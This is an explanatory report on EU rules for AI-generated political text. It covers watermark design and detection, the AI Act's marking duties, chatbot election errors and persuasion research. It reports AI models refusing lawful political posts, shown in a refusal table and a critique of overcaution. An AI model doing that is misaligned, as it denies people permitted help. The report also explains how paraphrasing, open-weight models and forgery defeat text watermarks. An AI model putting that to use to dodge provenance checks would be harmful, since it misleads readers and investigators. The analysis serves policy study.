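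The detector would give the probability that the model had written a text, and could give no result for very short texts. A shared tool would query the detectors for all widely used models, so readers would not have to guess which company's detector to use. Businesses that build products on another company's model would have no new duty, because the provider's detector would also cover their output.

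Knott and colleagues set no maximum error rate for detectors. They left that to the people who would interpret the law, because detectors and the methods for evading them would change. A company would have to show that its detector worked against the evasion methods in use at the time, on human-written and machine-generated text that was not in the detector's training data.

### How a watermark works

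Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that many later schemes build on. It uses the fact that a model often has several good choices for the next word. (Strictly, the method works on tokens, which are words or word fragments, but whole words make it easier to follow.)

1. Before the model chooses a word, the software feeds the previous word into a secret formula, which produces a number.
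2. That number determines how the software splits the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured words and a "red" list of all the others. In this example, a quarter of the vocabulary is green.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green word, and the model then chooses as usual.
4. The chosen word goes into the formula, which produces new lists for the next choice.

After "I heard this from my", the words "neighbour", "sister" and "colleague" all fit, so the bonus for green words can determine which one the model writes. After "Barack", the model will write "Obama" whether the name is green or red, because no other word is nearly as likely. The text therefore still reads naturally, but predictable passages carry little of the watermark.

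The detector needs the secret formula but not the model. It works out the lists again for each position in a text and counts the green words. Someone who does not know the formula will still use green words about 25% of the time by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this with a z-score:

z = (green words found − green words expected) / standard deviation

In a text of 200 words, the expected number of green words is 200 × 0.25 = 50. The standard deviation, which measures the usual variation around that number, is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.12. If the detector finds 90, z = (90 − 50) / 6.12, or about 6.5. A person would produce such a count by chance less than once in a billion texts.

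Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as machine-written if z is above 4, which requires 75 green words in this example. In theory, about 3 in 100,000 human texts would score above 4. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the real rate can be higher because the z-score relies on an approximation. Even at the theoretical rate, a platform that checked 10 million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 300.

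In their own experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of about 500 passages of 200 tokens each. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, typically ones in which the model had repeated text from its training data almost word for word.

### Short comments, paraphrase and unmarked models

The operator's comments are much shorter than 200 words. A 20-word comment written by a human would contain 5 green words on average. If the detector finds 9, the share is the same 45% as in the longer example, but z is only about 2.1. Roughly one human comment in 25 would score at least as high, so this result is too weak to show whether the comment was generated.

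A platform could get around this by combining comments. If it suspects that a group of accounts belongs together, it can check 100 of their comments as one text of 2,000 words. With 45% green words, z would be about 20. A watermark is therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding the accounts, and it works only if the comments come from a model whose watermark the platform can read.

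Paraphrasing is a bigger problem because changing a word can turn it from green to red and also changes the list for the word after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that someone would have to alter roughly a quarter of a long text to remove the watermark. That would be tedious by hand, but another language model can rewrite every sentence in seconds.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, had a small model paraphrase texts that carried one of three watermarks. These were Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, a variant called Unigram that uses one fixed green list, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its products. They filtered the paraphrases to keep only those close in meaning to the original. In 200 paraphrases of texts that the detectors had recognised as watermarked, the detectors found the watermark only once.

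The detectors had also missed most of the watermarked texts before any paraphrasing: 70% with Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, 83% with Unigram and 80% with SynthID. These figures come from 30 texts per method, and the 200 paraphrases all came from 20 texts. Google's own version of SynthID may do better. Differences between the models may partly explain the gap between these results and the 98.4% of 2023, since some models leave fewer choices of wording open than others.

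Tamim and Khan summarise a larger 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that supports their own finding on paraphrase. The study tested ten watermarking methods against twelve kinds of attack. SynthID recognised 99.8% of unaltered texts but only 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts once, every method recognised fewer than 30% of them.

Newer schemes still have this weakness. *VOW* (2026) tested its watermark against synonym replacement and paraphrasing by two OpenAI models, and limits its claims to text that remains relatively intact. *Look It Up* (2026) is closer to the operator's case because its prompts include reviews and social media posts. Its watermark gave meaningful protection when an attacker changed up to 10% of the text by deleting words or lightly paraphrasing. An AI judge rated the marked posts about as highly as unmarked ones, so the watermark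 probably would not make the comments less convincing.

But *Look It Up* also points out that an attacker who can edit text this well can often generate new text without a watermark. The software that picks each word adds the watermark as a separate step, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave that step out. With one more script, the operator could also have such a model rewrite comments generated by a better one.

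Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* concludes that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that detectors can identify most text from popular models. That would catch careless operators who copy comments straight from a chatbot. It would also help teachers and editors, because the people who send them machine text are mostly not trying to evade investigators. Brookings expects watermarks to have limited use when the stakes are high.

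### What Article 50 requires

The EU has made part of the Knott proposal law. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and able to work with other companies' systems "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that providers must meet these duties by the time a system reaches the market.

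This condition on release applies to far more companies than the duty to test for systemic risks, because it does not depend on the size of the model. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. If the operator writes a comment himself and has software correct the spelling, the result needs no mark.

Article 50 also requires deployers to disclose when text they publish on matters of public interest, including politics and elections, is AI-generated. Text under human review or editorial control is exempt, but according to the Commission's guidelines, a spelling check or a quick approval is not enough. The review must include checking the facts, and readers must be able to find out who is responsible. The exemption therefore carries a small duty of accuracy, since a newspaper can leave the label off an AI-generated election article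 only if someone has checked facts such as the polling date.

This rule does not cover the wrong date given to the voter, because a chatbot's answer to one user is not published text. The guidelines also exclude messages in small, closed groups on messaging apps. The operator's public comments probably require a label, since they communicate a supposed fact about an election and nobody takes editorial responsibility for them. But an operator posing as a worried grandmother will not label the comments as machine-written.

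### The marking code

In June 2026 the European Commission published the final version of its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with Article 50. It is separate from the Code of Practice on general-purpose models. Pedreschi, one of the researchers behind the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the part for providers. The code has providers test their marking and detection before release and regularly afterwards, including against paraphrasing and deliberate attempts to remove the mark. It sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers use their own, and national market surveillance authorities can review the results.

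Images, videos and documents such as PDFs normally need both a watermark and digitally signed information attached to the file. Plain text in a chat or on a website has no file to attach this information to, so the code accepts a watermark alone. It exempts text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. An operator who requests one comment at a time may therefore get unmarked text. If he requests 20 comments in a single reply, the reply is long enough to need a watermark, and each comment may carry a small part of it.

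The code permits logs only as a supplement to marking, with limited storage and controls for users. It also departs from the idea of a public detector. Because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, it lets providers restrict detectors for them, for now, to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. A local newspaper could then check a suspicious comment, but an ordinary reader could not. The code encourages providers to make detection available inside platforms, but does not list platforms among the experts. This is a weak point, because platforms are best placed to combine comments from suspicious accounts.

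By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a readable signal in the content that identifies the right detector. This is close to the shared tool in the 2023 proposal and should be in place before the French presidential election.

About 190 organisations had signed the code of practice by the end of July 2026. By 18 November the total was 266, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers. The providers that signed include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, the developer of Grok, or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 50.

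The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Breaches carry the same maximum fine as breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The grace period has only just ended, so it is too early to judge how well the marks work in ordinary use.

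### A legal duty of truth

A watermark would not help the Leipzig voter, who already knows that the answer she got came from a machine. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use the term "careless speech" for answers like hers, which are plausible and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Careless speech can cause harm without anyone intending it. They worry mainly that many small errors will gradually damage science, education and the facts that people in a democracy share.

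Wachter and colleagues looked for existing duties to tell the truth in European human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and product liability rules, and found only limited ones for particular sectors. They therefore drew on the duties of people whose work others rely on for knowledge, in science, education, archives and libraries, and used these to propose a duty for providers of both specialised and general-purpose language models.

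They also cited a German case about Google's autocomplete feature, which suggests the rest of a search as the user types. A court held Google liable for defamatory suggestions even though software had produced them. The case is a useful precedent for holding a company responsible for what its software writes, but it gives less support to testing before release, because the court generally expected Google to act only once it knew about a violation.

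In the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024), Wachter argues that current rules encourage companies to limit their liability and increase their profits rather than make their models more truthful. Possible remedies include fact-checking and confidence scores in the output. She and her co-authors want the public to help make decisions about truth through open, democratic processes, which partly addresses the fear that a company or a ministry would decide alone.

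### How often chatbots are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study, led by the BBC, gives some idea of how much would need correcting under such a duty. Participating journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers about the news. The most common problem was missing, misleading or incorrect sources, which seriously affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major errors of fact. An answer with a bad source can still be true, but the reader has no good way to confirm it.

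Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, McQue reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

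Journalists in 2025 judged answers about the news in many languages, while the American test covered practical questions about voting, so the 20% and 14% figures do not show that chatbots improved between the two studies. The American result is still more worrying for the Leipzig voter, because questions about how to vote usually have official answers that a chatbot can look up.

### Could anyone test for truth before release?

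A test for questions like hers is fairly easy to design. Election offices could supply 1,000 questions with official answers and keep them secret so that providers could not train a model on them. If a model got 14% wrong, the margin of error from the choice of questions would be about two percentage points, small enough to show that the model had exceeded an error limit of, say, 5%.

Testers would have to count refusals separately, because a model that declined every question about elections would make no errors but would help nobody. A model that admitted uncertainty and linked to the election office would serve voters well. A test could also check a model's confidence scores. About 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain should be right. This check matters because most wrong answers express no doubt, as *Wrong with Confidence* found.

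Such a test goes out of date whenever a government calls an election or a town moves a polling station, so someone would have to repeat it before each vote. The dispute over Claude raises another difficulty, because a model can behave differently in a chatbot with search and extra safeguards than through a developer interface. A truth test would need to cover the service people actually use.

Many political statements cannot be checked against an agreed answer. Testers can check whether polling day has moved, but economists may disagree about whether a new tram line will raise rents, and a fair answer has to reflect that disagreement. Careless speech, as Wachter and colleagues describe it, includes answers that are slightly misleading but contain no clearly false sentence. Judges could rate these answers, as the journalists did in 2025, but reasonable judges will differ, and a provider could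 challenge a ban based on their ratings. A legal limit on errors is therefore easiest to defend for a narrow set of questions with official answers, such as when, where and how to vote.

### What a deceiver can still do

A duty to answer truthfully does not prevent someone from asking for a falsehood. A duty that covered everything a model writes would also forbid novels, satire and practice speeches for the other side of a debate. A provider could have its model check requests for election comments against the official calendar and refuse to write any that give a false election date. The person asking could still use stories that are true but misleading.

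Detection fails for a different reason. It identifies where a text came from, not whether it is true. According to the marking code, labels are not meant to show how trustworthy the content is. Marks will appear on an accurate leaflet that a campaigner drafts with a chatbot, but not on lies that a paid writer produces. If readers come to expect marks on machine-written text, they may trust an unmarked comment more than they should.

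Tamim and Khan cite research in which attackers forged all three kinds of watermark tested. Someone trying to mislead people could use such a forgery to make a detector label a candidate's genuine statement as machine-written.

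## The case that the duties are out of proportion to the harm

Testing, platform duties, watermarks and a duty of truth all cost money, and most of them restrict somebody. Some critics think the harm from generated text is too small to justify this. They expect nervous providers to refuse lawful political speech, and small or open developers to struggle with rules that large companies can afford to follow. They also doubt that the duties would help much, because they think misinformation spreads when people want it and someone with an audience passes it on, and making text cheaper to produce doesn't change either condition.

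### Deciding what is false

A provider that has to reduce misinformation must decide what counts as misinformation. It can check a polling date against the official calendar, but it has no comparable source for the claim that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory in China, which people still dispute. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States, says that if a user asks whether the virus leaked, a chatbot can reasonably give the most reliable information or the range of views. If the user instead asks for a social media post arguing that it did, the think tank wants any refusal to meet human rights standards.

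It takes those standards from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Governments may restrict expression only through clear rules, only for purposes such as protecting public health or other people's rights, and only as far as necessary. The UN's expert on free expression says they may not ban information "simply because it is false". The treaty binds governments, but the think tank argues that AI companies should meet the same standards.

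Seven of the eight companies examined had rules on disinformation, but none both defined the term and explained what harm the rules should prevent. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba offered no definition. The eighth, xAI, only asked users not to mislead people, for example about where a text or image came from.

The think tank's researchers make a similar complaint about the AI Act. In Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI*, they call its duties on systemic risk dangerously vague because the definition of systemic risk extends to negative effects on "society as a whole". Even so, they ranked the EU a close second to the United States among six major economies for how well AI policy respects free expression, but warned that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act could weaken that position.

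The Code of Practice is more specific than the Act, but its definition of harmful manipulation still requires judgement. Every election campaign tries to change the beliefs of a large population, and the definition distinguishes manipulation from campaigning mainly by the word "distortion". The provider has to decide when a one-sided post about rents and tram lines becomes a distortion, and the AI Office may later disagree.

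### What chatbots refuse

The Future of Free Speech also sent eight models the same 64 lawful but controversial prompts in August and September 2025. Twenty-four asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The topics included transgender athletes in women's sport, Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. The group counted an answer as accepted even if it added counterarguments, but as a refusal if it contradicted the request.

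| Model | Arguments accepted | Facebook posts accepted | All prompts accepted | Same company, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | – |
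| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | – |

The American and French models set out every argument, but most were more cautious about posts that a user could publish straight away. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about two in five of them. The Chinese models refused to set out arguments only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre.

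The caution about posts has a drawback and probably a benefit. A post that blames Ukraine for the war is lawful opinion, and a citizen may sincerely want help writing it, but a Russian influence operation might order the same post.

These results do not show that the AI Act causes refusals. The test began within weeks of the Act's duties on general-purpose models taking effect, and a year before the Commission could enforce them. Refusals had also fallen since 2024 at all three companies in the earlier test, although that test used fewer prompts. The companies apparently chose how cautious to be, and could change this quickly. The stronger argument is about what they will choose now, because a provider can face a large fine for doing too little about a systemic risk, while none of the four duties in Article 55 limits refusals.

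The think tank submitted each prompt once, in English, and looked only at the first reply. Its researchers chose the topics, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users are refused.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, found in *An Export We Don't Want* that models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries that restrict speech, but only 14% of those about permissive countries. The stated reasons for refusal varied, and included that criticising certain authorities might be illegal. A user in a free country who asks for a satirical verse about a foreign ruler could therefore face restrictions similar to those the ruler imposes at home.

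The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* adds that a model's refusals can suppress speech in every product built on it, and that users cannot easily notice this. Gebru and colleagues made the same observation about bias and concluded that providers should fix the model. But a provider's change to the model affects all of those products, so it can improve 500 town-hall chatbots or make them all refuse a reasonable question.

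### Who bears the burden

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers. Meta also objected that the Code went further than the Act. Kaplan warned that it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral and other European AI firms had recently asked for a two-year delay to the Act, but the Commission declined.

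A provider that sets its own risk limits under the Code cannot be sure that the AI Office will agree with them. Meta's refusal to sign does not remove this uncertainty, because Article 55 still binds the company. Meta later signed the separate code on marking AI-generated content, so it does not reject every European code.

The worry about small developers applies to some duties more than others. Only a handful of large providers have to test for systemic risk, but even a start-up with ten employees has to mark generated content.

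The Code is hard for open-weight developers to follow, largely regardless of size. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand further training meant to remove them, but a developer cannot control such training once it has published the model's parameters. A strict reading could therefore discourage open release altogether, including to the researchers and small firms that build on such models because they cannot afford to train their own.

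California's and New York's laws on the most advanced models have a narrower target, catastrophic harm, which a flood of misleading comments would not normally cause. The burden that Europe's approach to text adds beyond those laws is smaller than the burden of the whole Code, because a provider that already tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks has evaluators, a framework and a reporting process in place. Adding manipulation means more scenarios and experiments, and perhaps some delay, so a smaller benefit would justify it.

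### Why more text need not do more harm

Generated text has to pass through several stages before it affects an election. Someone must read it, some readers must believe it, and some of those who believe it must change what they do. Suppose 50,000 people see at least one of the operator's 10,000 comments about polling day. If 2% believe it and half of those would otherwise have voted, 500 people stay at home. A faster model might let the operator post 100,000 comments. But if platforms still show them to the same 50,000 people, and the extra comments convince nobody new, the number stays at 500. (All these figures are invented.)

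Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that the supply of falsehoods rarely limits the spread of misinformation. The internet already contains far more falsehoods than anyone reads, and unlike good journalism they are seldom behind a paywall, yet the average user consumes very little. A small, active group that seeks out such content consumes most of it, and its members tend to distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. A model that writes more misinformation does not increase the number of people who want it or the time they have to read it.

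Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that better-written misinformation would have little effect. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see it, and models can help honest journalists too. Because reliable content is so much more common, they estimate that models would have to increase misinformation's appeal by 20 to 100 times as much as they increase reliable content's appeal for misinformation to gain overall. They knew of no argument for so large a difference.

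Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that people who spread falsehoods often don't need high-quality content. A real photograph with the wrong caption can mislead people. Trust in the source also matters more than polish, so a shaky phone video that the BBC has checked will be more convincing than a perfect one from a stranger.

This explains well why people share stories about corrupt politicians or dangerous vaccines. It applies less well to the operator's comments, because hardly anyone goes looking for a wrong polling date. Voters are protected from those comments if they never see them or if they check the date elsewhere. Both protections are weaker where good information is scarce. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect in such places, though they see no reason why it would do better than other falsehoods. The 2023 paper also relies mainly on evidence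 from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and its conclusions may not hold elsewhere.

### What researchers counted in the 2023 and 2024 elections

If language models and image generators had transformed election misinformation, fact-checkers would probably have found a lot of generated content. Simon and Altay collected their counts from a period when countries with nearly half the world's population held elections.

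| Place | What researchers or companies counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 confirmed cases |
| EU and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% were deepfakes |
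| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers examined | Under 1% |

In a worldwide collection of AI uses in elections, half were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording that suggested electoral fraud by a pro-European candidate went viral. Some commentators said it decided the result. Simon and Altay consider its effect unclear and give more weight to existing distrust and pro-Russian sentiment, which also help explain why so many people shared the recording.

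The counts are reassuring about deepfakes but are much weaker evidence about text. An expert can often recognise a fake recording, and the person it imitates can deny having said the words. A 20-word comment written by a model looks like one written by a person, and no detector can reliably tell them apart. A fact-checker who finds the operator's comment will record that it gives a false polling date but may never learn that a model wrote it. The share of text involving AI could therefore be well above the figures in the table.

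Simon and Altay think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on the elections but not subtler ones, and they call for much better data. They also acknowledge that experts' warnings may have helped prevent some harm. If platforms and election offices prepared for AI because of those warnings, the quiet election year was partly a result of the precautions that critics now consider excessive.

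### More text: a propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked operation, posed as an American news site with invented journalists. Researchers can directly compare the operation before and after it began using AI because they could identify when it switched. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from sources such as the hard-right Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, replacing their names with its own. Around 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media. Outsiders know this partly because the published text included notes generated by the model, including one that identified it as GPT-3 and another about the article's cynical tone towards NATO and the American government.

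Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared 22,889 articles from the months before and after the site adopted AI. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers chose a busy earlier period as the baseline, because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of subjects. Crime and guns came up more often, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They could not rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time, for example by hiring more people.

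To see whether quality suffered, they showed 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine, using ten from each period. An article from either period made readers more likely to agree with its main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The experiment measured the amount of text and readers' agreement with it, but not how many people visited the site or how anyone voted. AI made the propaganda no more convincing, which supports the critics in one respect. But the operation more than doubled its output with no measurable loss of effect, so each article probably became cheaper to produce.

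*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election, in which 400 people produced almost 1,000 items a week at the peak, or about two and a half each. Today a script using a language model could generate a week's text in an afternoon. But the campaign reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without a language model, and researchers still disagree about what it achieved.

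### More readers: who passes the story on

DC Weekly's most successful story falsely claimed that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. It was one of more than a dozen carefully invented stories that the site helped to spread. Wack and colleagues think the stream of copied and rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper to visitors who came for the yacht story.

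This fits Simon and Altay's emphasis on distribution. Politicians with large followings did more to spread the yacht story than another thousand articles could have. OpenAI's 2026 report on misuse also attributed reach mainly to who posted the text. Neither case shows that supply is irrelevant, though. A fake newspaper needs new articles every day, and AI can provide them without obvious plagiarism. The operation also set up several similar sites that used AI within months of being exposed.

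The case also does not make testing new models before release look very useful. The operator asked for slanted versions of real news articles, as a commentator might, and the model that wrote them was older than ChatGPT.

Volume could still matter if it lets a claim reach the same people many times. People are more likely to believe a statement they have already heard, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains how a campaign could exploit it. Older campaigns often posted one message word for word from many accounts, whereas a model can rephrase it for each account. Simon and Altay doubt that the effect works well outside the laboratory. In one study, repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. In another, the effect disappeared when people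 did not trust the source. The operator uses the persona of a worried grandmother to get around this distrust, because readers may trust a neighbour.

### Changed beliefs: what makes a chatbot persuasive

The evidence that models can change minds is strongest for conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk about a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

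The most persuasive standard version, a March 2025 release of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

In this experiment, giving the model personal details about the listener added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, though many people fear that models will persuade by exploiting such details. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

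Those claims also became less accurate. Overall, 81% were accurate by the researchers' measure. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of methods the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

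Falsehood does not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of packing many claims into a short conversation. This partly agrees with Simon and Altay, who thought models might persuade best when the facts support their case. It also means that a propagandist could persuade people with mostly true claims, which an accuracy test would not catch.

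The experiment also bears on which developers the duties cover. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, write at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model then picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about one-thirteenth of the computing power at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so its developer would not normally have had to test it for manipulation. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI would have a chance to notice anyone copying the method that way.

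Models have since improved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. At least for conversations, this result weakens Simon and Altay's claim from a year earlier that language models were not necessarily better than the most effective existing messages.

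Both experiments measured attitudes among people who had agreed to take part. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they continued for seven on average, so many apparently found the discussion interesting. However, they had already set aside time for a study, and the researchers consider it unclear how many people would choose to have a long political argument with a machine.

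The operator's comments involve no conversation, and a reader spends seconds on each. Even the 7-point effect of a 200-word message probably overestimates the effect of a two-sentence comment that the reader may scroll past.

### Changed votes

A change in someone's attitude may not change their vote. If 1% of voters have a conversation that moves them by 10 points, average opinion across the electorate shifts by 0.1 points. If 40% of the effect remains a month later, the shift is then about 0.04 points. That could matter in a very close referendum, but in most elections nobody could detect it.

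Another reason for caution is that ordinary campaigning had little effect on voters in field experiments. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 experiments which estimated that advertising and personal contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Another study showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 online adverts over eight months. It found effects on turnout so small that they were distinguishable from zero only because the study was so large. Unlike the persuasion experiments, these experiments measured political behaviour, but they tested conventional campaigning rather than chatbots that can reply to voters.

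Based on this evidence, Simon and Altay think other threats deserve more attention, including voter purges, the intimidation of election officials and attacks on the press. They add that broad rules against AI misinformation could stifle legitimate political debate while missing these threats. Time that officials spend on chatbot rules is also time they cannot spend protecting polling staff. But this argument about priorities does not show that a modest duty on a dozen large companies would harm elections.

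The advertising studies are a poor guide to the effects of misinformation meant to stop people from voting. An advert tries to make people prefer a different candidate, which is hard because most have long-standing loyalties. A false polling date is meant to keep people from voting, whichever candidate they prefer. In New Hampshire in 2024, up to 20,000 voters received automated phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech. The calls went straight to voters, so reaching them did not depend on their appetite for misinformation. The number of calls does not show how many people stayed at home, and none of these studies measured that.

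### Wrong answers need no distribution

The argument from demand and distribution does not apply to the Leipzig voter, because she asked the chatbot herself and got its answer directly.

Simon, Altay and Mercier set such errors aside in 2023, partly because the models were changing so quickly. They expected the errors to mislead some people with little online experience, but saw no clear way for the mistakes of well-meaning users to spread and become a significant risk to society. But if a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, the answer does not have to spread from person to person to reach many people.

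In 2025 Simon and Altay cited an international survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics, but by the 2026 American midterms McQue was reporting that millions of Americans were turning to it for election information. Nobody has measured how many votes were lost because of the chatbots' wrong answers.

Free speech objections are also much weaker here. A provider can test whether its model gives the official polling date, and train it to link to the election office when its answer is uncertain, without ruling on any political opinion or refusing anyone's Facebook post.

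## Whether tests before release can measure misuse of text

Testers can check a chatbot's answer about polling day against the official calendar, but they have no similar way to check for misuse, because the harm depends on what the operator does with the text. They therefore measure something related to the harm and infer the harm from it. Developers and researchers do this in four main ways.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
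|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | How often a model declines harmful requests | Whether the text would deceive anyone |
| Experiment on people | Whether talking to a model changes beliefs or actions | Text that someone else posts for people to read |
| Simulated deployment | How often a new model would misbehave in ordinary conversations | Rare users, and customers outside the sample |
| Manual review | What skilled testers can get out of a model | How often it happens, and whatever the testers don't try |

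### Counting refusals

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London built a refusal test that closely resembles the operator's scheme. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, they wrote 2,200 requests, half about voting in British towns and half about members of Parliament. The requests follow the stages of a campaign. The model has to write the opening of a news article, a profile for a fake account, a post complaining about the news and a reply agreeing with the post. The false claims include that the voting date in a particular town is moving to 26 July and that a library card counts as voter identification.

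The researchers sent the requests to 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Only three (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10% of the requests on either subject. Across all 13, the refusal rate was 6.8% for voting and 12.4% for members of Parliament. The oldest models seldom refused but often wrote gibberish or missed the point, so a low refusal rate does not always mean that the operator gets usable text.

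These models are all old now, and their refusal rates are a poor guide to current products, but the problems with the method remain. A single refusal rate would have hidden two patterns. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of 50 harmless election questions, which suggests that they were avoiding the subject of elections as much as recognising deception. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered the harmless questions, so a model can recognise deception without avoiding the subject. All three models refused more often when the request called for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one.

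Many of the requests also look innocent, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the 1,100 requests about voting, 100 ask only for the social media profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town, which a novelist might also want. If a model writes the profile, the test counts it as complying with a malicious request, although nothing in the request shows malice. Narayanan and Kapoor described the same difficulty with phishing emails.

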